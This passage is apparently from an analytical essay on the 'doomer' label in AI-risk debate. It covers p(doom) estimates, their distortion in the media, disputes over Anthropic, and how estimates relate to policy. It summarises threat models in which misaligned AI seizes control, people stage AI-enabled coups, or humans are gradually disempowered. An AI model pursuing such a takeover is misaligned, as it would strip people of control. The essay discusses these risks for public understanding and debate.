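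A person who feels sure of dying may think they have little to lose, but the stakes can seem overwhelming even without near-certainty. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is 800 million deaths in expectation, so a disturbed reader could draw the same terrible conclusion from Hubinger's estimate as from Yudkowsky's. If the problem is the size of the stakes, it applies to nearly every serious warning about AI, and to warnings about nuclear war. If the problem is hopelessness, the remedy is to offer people something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that this was why nonviolent organizing now mattered more.

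PauseAI, which drew much of the scrutiny after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, condemned the attack. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes its statement that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for." The group said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, had received a moderator warning for one of them, and had no other involvement. Its founder's p(doom) is 40%, so the group was not founded on certainty of doom.

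Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He called the attack horrifying and didn't think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he said in an interview that "arguments about stakes this high can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action", and that preventing radicalization therefore had to be an active, ongoing effort.

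A label for the whole group is useful here because people who warn the same audience about the same danger share an interest in keeping that audience peaceful, and it is reasonable to ask all of them to help. Covarrubias came close to saying so himself. But anyone who wants to prevent the next attack needs to know which claims and which groups make violence more likely, and the label "the doomers" doesn't show that. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had expelled Stop AI's two founders from Pause AI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people who want to destroy technology violently are clearly distinct from those who want to regulate or pause it, though the two are easy to conflate.

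"Incite" is also a serious accusation, and a group label lets someone make it without saying who incited whom. If Krishnan had named Yudkowsky, readers could have compared the accusation with what Yudkowsky wrote. Instead, it applied to everyone under the label, including Hinton and Bengio, so no particular person could answer it.

### Alarm, blunder or marketing

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted a larger argument about motives. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought AI companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

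Hubinger backed him with the estimate of more than 10% and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios.

Many politicians were alarmed. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was unmoved and said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models and had already moved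 about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

Other people thought that Hubinger had made a terrible mistake, or that Anthropic was frightening the public on purpose. Axios reported both interpretations and noted that the company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing theory is that saying a product might kill everyone makes it sound very powerful, which attracts investors. Critics also suspected AI companies of inviting regulations that only the largest of them could afford to follow.

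The theory fits Coxon badly. He quit two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Hubinger still worked there, so his motives are harder to judge from the outside, but his post was at least a risky way to advertise the company. Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded by demanding that Anthropic's listing be put on hold until "the claims of the whistleblower" could be investigated. He had declared the doomer narratives wrong 13 months earlier. He may not have changed his mind about them, since a warning from inside a company is useful to its critics even if they don't believe it.

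In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport read Hubinger's post as something closer to a threat. He doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He objected that employees of an American company had described their product as a potential mass killer and then shown no interest in stopping. Newport gets the tone of the post wrong, but he takes the 10% figure seriously, and most people would expect a company to stop at that level of risk.

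### How one in ten became a prediction

Much of the coverage changed either Coxon's "could" or the odds Hubinger gave. The celebrity news site TMZ covered Coxon in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026). The San Francisco site SFist covered Hubinger in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), and the Gulf newspaper site GDN Online also reported his estimate.

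| Source | Wording | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| TMZ | Coxon is telling us "just how much time we have left" | A possibility becomes a countdown |
| Lennard | Do tech leaders think AI models are "likely" to kill all humans? | Over 10% becomes "likely" |
| Newport | The companies "likely can't prevent" an accidental catastrophe | Over 10% becomes "likely" |
| Marcus | AI "is not going to kill all humans by 2030" | The title rebuts a forecast that Coxon didn't make |
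| Maxwell | A 10% chance "without proper safeguards" | "More than" disappears, and a condition appears |
| GDN Online | A greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" | Read literally, a chance that AI will be able to kill everyone |

The last two make Hubinger sound less worried than he is, so not every error reinforces the stereotype. Marcus's article is more accurate than its title, since he describes Coxon as saying that humanity "might" not be here in five years.

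The titles by Marcus and Tenbarge show how the misreading hides the real disagreement. Tenbarge doesn't believe AI will kill us all. Hubinger doesn't believe it will within the decade either, if his estimate is close to 10%. Marcus told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human, which suggests an estimate near zero. The two sides disagree about whether the risk is roughly zero or somewhat more than 10%, and neither thinks extinction by 2030 is the likely outcome.

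Jake Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Like Shendruk, he says that no data support the figure. He thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong without giving percentages.

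He is probably right that many listeners give the figure too much authority. But leaving it out wouldn't have prevented this misunderstanding. Coxon's most-quoted sentence has no percentage, and TMZ still turned it into a countdown. Conditions get lost as easily as probabilities do. On Fox News, Coxon warned that unless development slows, AI could be capable of a global takeover by 2030, according to the program's summary, which The Daily Wire reproduced. A viewer who remembers this as "AI will take over by 2030" has lost the "unless", the "could" and the "capable of". Hubinger's number at least lets a careful reader check whether he expects to die.

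### Should people stop using the word?

Some people who work on AI safety would like to drop the word "doomer", mainly because they think it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks there's a 30% chance of catastrophe can revise that number next month, but being a doomer is more like belonging to a political party, which people find harder to change. The label also creates an opposing group of anti-doomers, and each side starts to judge arguments by who made them. It seems impolite, too, to call a group by a word that most of its members didn't choose and many dislike.

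They suggest the plainer terms "AI pessimist", for someone who thinks a bad outcome is quite likely, and "AI concerned", for someone who thinks it is likely enough to worry about. Longer descriptions, such as "people who put the risk above 80%", are clumsy, but that may be useful if it encourages writers to discuss arguments instead of groups.

"AI pessimist" would be a better label than "doomer" only if people used it narrowly. Of the 35 people on the volunteer-edited list who don't dismiss the risk, ten expect doom, and the term suits them well. Journalists who replaced every "doomer" with "pessimist" would be more polite, but they would still mislabel Amodei, who expects things to go "really, really great" if they don't go terribly.

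The best argument for keeping "doomer" is that if enough people cheerfully use it about themselves, it may stop being an insult and become a convenient nickname, as "rats" has for members of the rationalist community around LessWrong. The word is short and already well known. A campaign against it might only make it more attractive to people who enjoy annoying the campaigners.

Shapira's example suggests that this can work on a small scale. His audience knows that he means about 50%, because he constantly says so and asks his guests for their own figures. Krishnan's readers had no figure for "the doomers". People who call themselves doomers can explain what they mean by the word, but their explanation doesn't determine what a White House official means by applying it to Hinton.

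## Disagreements that the label hides

Calling someone a doomer gives a listener little idea of what they fear or want done about it. The label covers people who want to outlaw superintelligence and people who work at companies trying to build it. Some expect an AI to seize control, while others are more afraid of its owners.

### What could go wrong

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort the dangers by who or what is mainly responsible. People may misuse AI, AI systems may pursue the wrong goals, or AI may change society for the worse without any one person or system misbehaving. They put concentration of power in the last category, but people can also concentrate power deliberately, as in a coup, so it makes sense to treat it separately.

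The best-known fear is that misaligned AI will take control. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is mostly about this, but people who are much less pessimistic share the fear. When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic, he wrote that he was "substantially more worried about classic existential risk from misalignment" than he thought was typical there. He expected this to affect how much he stressed misalignment compared with other threats he cares about, such as AI-powered authoritarianism.

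Amodei covers several dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but among the ways people could use AI for mass destruction, biology worries him most. Even an AI that obeys its users could let one determined person do what used to take a team of experts.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about small groups seizing power. They argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but could do without it if they could replace those people with AI systems.

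*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe without a coup or rebellion. Companies, governments and cultures have to serve people to some extent because they depend on people's work, taxes and attention. If AI supplies all of these, people could slowly lose their influence without anyone intending it. David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, are among the six people on the volunteer-edited list who expect doom without being near-certain. A reader who takes their estimates to mean a robot uprising may be mistaken.

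Most people concerned about AI risk have more than one of these fears, but reducing one danger can make another worse. A single government-run AI project might have more time for safety work than competing companies do, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download would spread that power, but terrorists would get some of it. Even successful alignment has a drawback, because an army of machines that never disobeys would help someone carry out a coup. At the February 2026 summit, people who lead work on existential risks were more eager to see additional work on human takeovers than on misaligned AI.

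People who mainly fear misaligned AI also disagree about how it would take over. In *More Was Possible*, Collier says she seriously worries about superintelligence, but she rejects the idea that any book raising the alarm must be helpful. "Details matter", she writes, because slightly different takeover stories lead to different research and policies. In her view, the strict chip controls that Yudkowsky and Soares propose make sense only if the danger comes from a single AI that improves itself very quickly and that no other system can monitor or counter. If AI improves more continuously, researchers can learn from today's systems and have more than one chance to get alignment right.

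Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump. Rob Bensinger defends the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The speed of progress makes little difference to what governments should do if Bensinger is right, but if Collier is right, it could determine whether they need to stop AI development or supervise it.

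### What to do about it

Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed halt goes furthest. They would limit chips and also ban research into training AI with fewer of them, since otherwise a small, hidden stock would eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, they think a coalition should bomb a rogue state's data centers even if that state threatens nuclear war in response.

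In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Signers didn't have to agree on how to enforce the ban or how long it should last, and it wouldn't affect most uses of AI. PauseAI wants a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems well before anyone reached superintelligence.

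Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather speed up some technologies than stop others. He wants people to develop tools that favor defenders, such as better cybersecurity and air filtration that makes pandemics harder to start. Such tools are a natural response to misuse, and spreading them widely also avoids concentrating power. It is less clear how much air filtration would help against a superintelligence that had thousands of other options.

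MacAskill's many partial measures include technical research, monitoring of computing power and ways to slow down a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He also leaned toward thinking that slightly faster development now would be good for safety, though he said he often changed his mind. In his response to Bensinger, he reasoned that if this period comes sooner, the world will have fewer chips, so self-improving AI won't get as far before it runs short of computing power. He also expected the public to recognize the danger earlier.

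Amodei and Hubinger work at a leading AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Coxon said the company's staff carry on because they believe no rival would be as responsible. He resigned instead and urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

Carlsmith joined the same company despite agreeing with much of Coxon's case. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence and that, in a wiser world, none would be allowed to build it. But he didn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, since others would carry on. He considered several objections to working there:

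- The company might do more harm than good by intensifying the race. He thought it did more good on balance, because leading companies can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as sharing evidence of danger, but he was less sure than he would have liked.
- People who want to restrain AI companies might achieve more from outside. He replied that the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, since otherwise a pause would only delay the problem.
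- The job might limit what he could say, or change what he believed. He negotiated the right to publish most of his writing without approval and said that if he still couldn't write as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.
- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on safety. He accepted that he was adding to this problem.

People concerned about AI risk disagree about whether safety researchers should work at Anthropic. The Effective Altruism Forum post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* argues that they should leave, partly because the writer thinks the community has focused heavily on misuse and misalignment and can't ignore conflict or huge concentrations of power. A researcher who fears only misalignment has less reason to worry about making one company very powerful.

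Not everyone who works at an AI company wants AI development to go faster. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

These positions are easy to confuse, even for someone like Bensinger, who has worked in the field for years. He read MacAskill's short review of the book as more or less telling governments to sit back while companies raced. MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of describing a one-in-10,000 chance. Shlegeris told Bensinger he had misunderstood, and MacAskill confirmed this.

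The confusion may also have cost the field money. MacAskill recalled trying to persuade someone to fund AI safety. This person took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a large part of the reason. This is one anecdote, but it shows how equating a field with its most drastic position can put off someone who would support the rest of its work.

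### The statement against Anthropic

The argument over Anthropic escalated on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares went on sale to the public, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

The same nonprofit had organized the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which Hendrycks and Amodei both signed. Three and a half years later, Hendrycks accused Amodei's company of adding to the danger.

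Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, summarizes the Center's three charges against Anthropic: that it warned about AI that improves itself while presenting this ability to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Many people concerned about AI risk had once viewed the company much more favorably. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* recounts that the safety community broadly supported the founders when they left OpenAI in 2021, and that leading figures encouraged engineers to apply for jobs there. In 2025 Alexander still counted helping "responsible companies like Anthropic stay in the race" among the aims of most people in AI safety.

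The signers disagreed about far more than Anthropic's critics usually do. Leahy, Tegmark and Yampolskiy, three of the four people on the volunteer-edited list who are nearly certain of doom, signed, and so did Soares. Irving, who puts the chance at about 50%, and Meindertsma, who puts it at 40%, also signed. But so did Gary Marcus, who knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective.

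The signatories even included accelerationists such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos and wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." The wording made it easier for them to sign together, because it warned that self-improving AI could both "concentrate power and escape human control". Someone who doesn't believe in the second danger could still sign because of the first.

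*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement didn't stop investors from putting more than $81 billion into the company the signers were attacking. But the dispute is hard to explain as one between doomers and their opponents, since Hubinger, whose warning had caused alarm in September, works for that company.

PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside unusual allies such as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

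### Does probability predict policy?

It sometimes does. Shapira thought that Tegmark's estimate of over 90% and Ball's of under 0.1% explained most of their disagreement about policy, and he is probably right. A person who expects AI to end in disaster has an obvious reason to want it stopped, and a person who thinks the chance is below one in 1,000 has little reason to accept large costs to prevent it. But these two estimates are about as far apart as any in the debate. The link is much weaker among people with moderate estimates:

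| Person | Estimate | Chosen course |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | 1–10% | Favors many partial measures |
| Vitalik Buterin | About 10% | Promotes defensive technology |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Does alignment research at Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Signed the call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | Signed the call to prohibit superintelligence |
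| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Founded the AI company xAI |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Runs Anthropic |
| Joep Meindertsma | 40% | Founded PauseAI |

Bengio and Musk have given almost the same estimate of the risk, but Bengio wants to prohibit superintelligence, while Musk started a company to compete in advanced AI. Amodei's estimate is higher than Hinton's, but Hinton signed the call for a ban and Amodei did not. These people were answering somewhat different questions, so small differences between their estimates mean little. Even so, readers could not tell from the estimates alone who wants a ban and who is building advanced AI.

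A p(doom) measures how large the danger is, but a decision depends on how much a particular action would change it. If Hubinger resigned from Anthropic, the risk might go down because the company would find it harder to compete, or up because someone less careful would take over his work. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could disagree about which effect is more likely.

Attitudes to risk also matter, and economists can estimate how much. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept when deciding whether to let AI take over the economy. Growth might rise from 1.75% a year to 30% if the takeover goes well, but everyone dies at once if it goes badly.

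The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the equations imply that the planner would accept a risk of up to about 45% if every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, but only up to about 0.3% if each doubling is worth about 30% less than the one before. In the second case, people already have more than 99% of the well-being that consumption could ever give them, so they would be risking nearly all of it for a very small gain.

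Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore go ahead under the first assumption and refuse under the second. Growiec and Prettner find the second more realistic, but they warn that economists have little experience applying such models to extinction. They also suspect that the few people who will make the decision, such as the heads of AI companies, are unusually willing to take risks.

People concerned about AI risk also disagree about whose lives to count. Roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. A person who cares only about people alive today, and who expects safe AI to prevent nearly all of those deaths, might accept up to about 0.7 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get it a year earlier. A person who also counts future generations would accept far less, because extinction would prevent all of them from living.

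### Is 10% alarming enough?

The best defense of the label is that these disagreements matter little to an outsider. Even a 5% chance of AI killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive means 400 million expected deaths, around five times the death toll of the Second World War. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Few passengers would ask whether the true figure was 10% or 95%. They would want Boeing to stop, and they might reasonably use one word for everyone who gave such warnings.

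Bensinger makes a similar comparison in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but adds that if the plane were the only one leaving a war zone, people might still board it, though they would be desperate for a better option and loud about how bad the situation was. This is closer to how Carlsmith sees his choice, since he thinks the only good excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will do it anyway. Bensinger also says that agreement on monitoring, government involvement and the possible need for a halt matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or something worse.

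In *Book Review*, Alexander gives a reason not to let a small probability of disaster alone decide what society does. People have made serious cases that falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates could lead to disaster, and it is hard to be more than 90% sure that each of them is wrong. A society that overturned everything for each 5–10% risk would never stop doing so, and some of its responses would be terrible, as when fear of overpopulation led governments to forcibly sterilize millions of people. Alexander still thinks there is more reason to worry about AI than about falling sperm counts, and that it is especially important to prevent the AI problem rather than react to it. But he treats deciding which dangers deserve a drastic response as a matter of practical wisdom, with no simple rule.

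A 5% risk from AI may be enough to alarm a reasonable person, just as a 5% chance of a crash would be enough to keep them off an aircraft. If so, someone's alarm is very weak evidence that they put the risk above 90%. The aircraft comparison therefore supports concern about AI, but anyone who uses it to defend the word "doomer" has to give up the assumption that doomers are certain of doom.

The difference between 10% and 95% also matters a great deal when people discuss what to give up for safety. Suppose new safety rules would cut the risk by a fifth. They would lower it from 95% to 76%, or from 10% to 8%, and either reduction would be well worth some money and delay. Now suppose governments could remove the risk with a worldwide halt, but enforcing it carried a 15% chance of an equally bad catastrophe, such as a war that ended civilization or a permanent global dictatorship. The total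 risk would then be 15%, a large reduction for someone who had put it at 95% but an increase of half for someone who had put it at 10%.

These numbers are invented, and a halt might be much safer than that. But they show why people who agree that the situation is alarming can agree on modest precautions and still disagree about drastic ones. Shlegeris made a related point to Bensinger. He accepted that weaker claims about the danger were the main ones that mattered for decisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares had built their book around the much stronger claim that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and he thought it was fair for MacAskill to criticize that claim.
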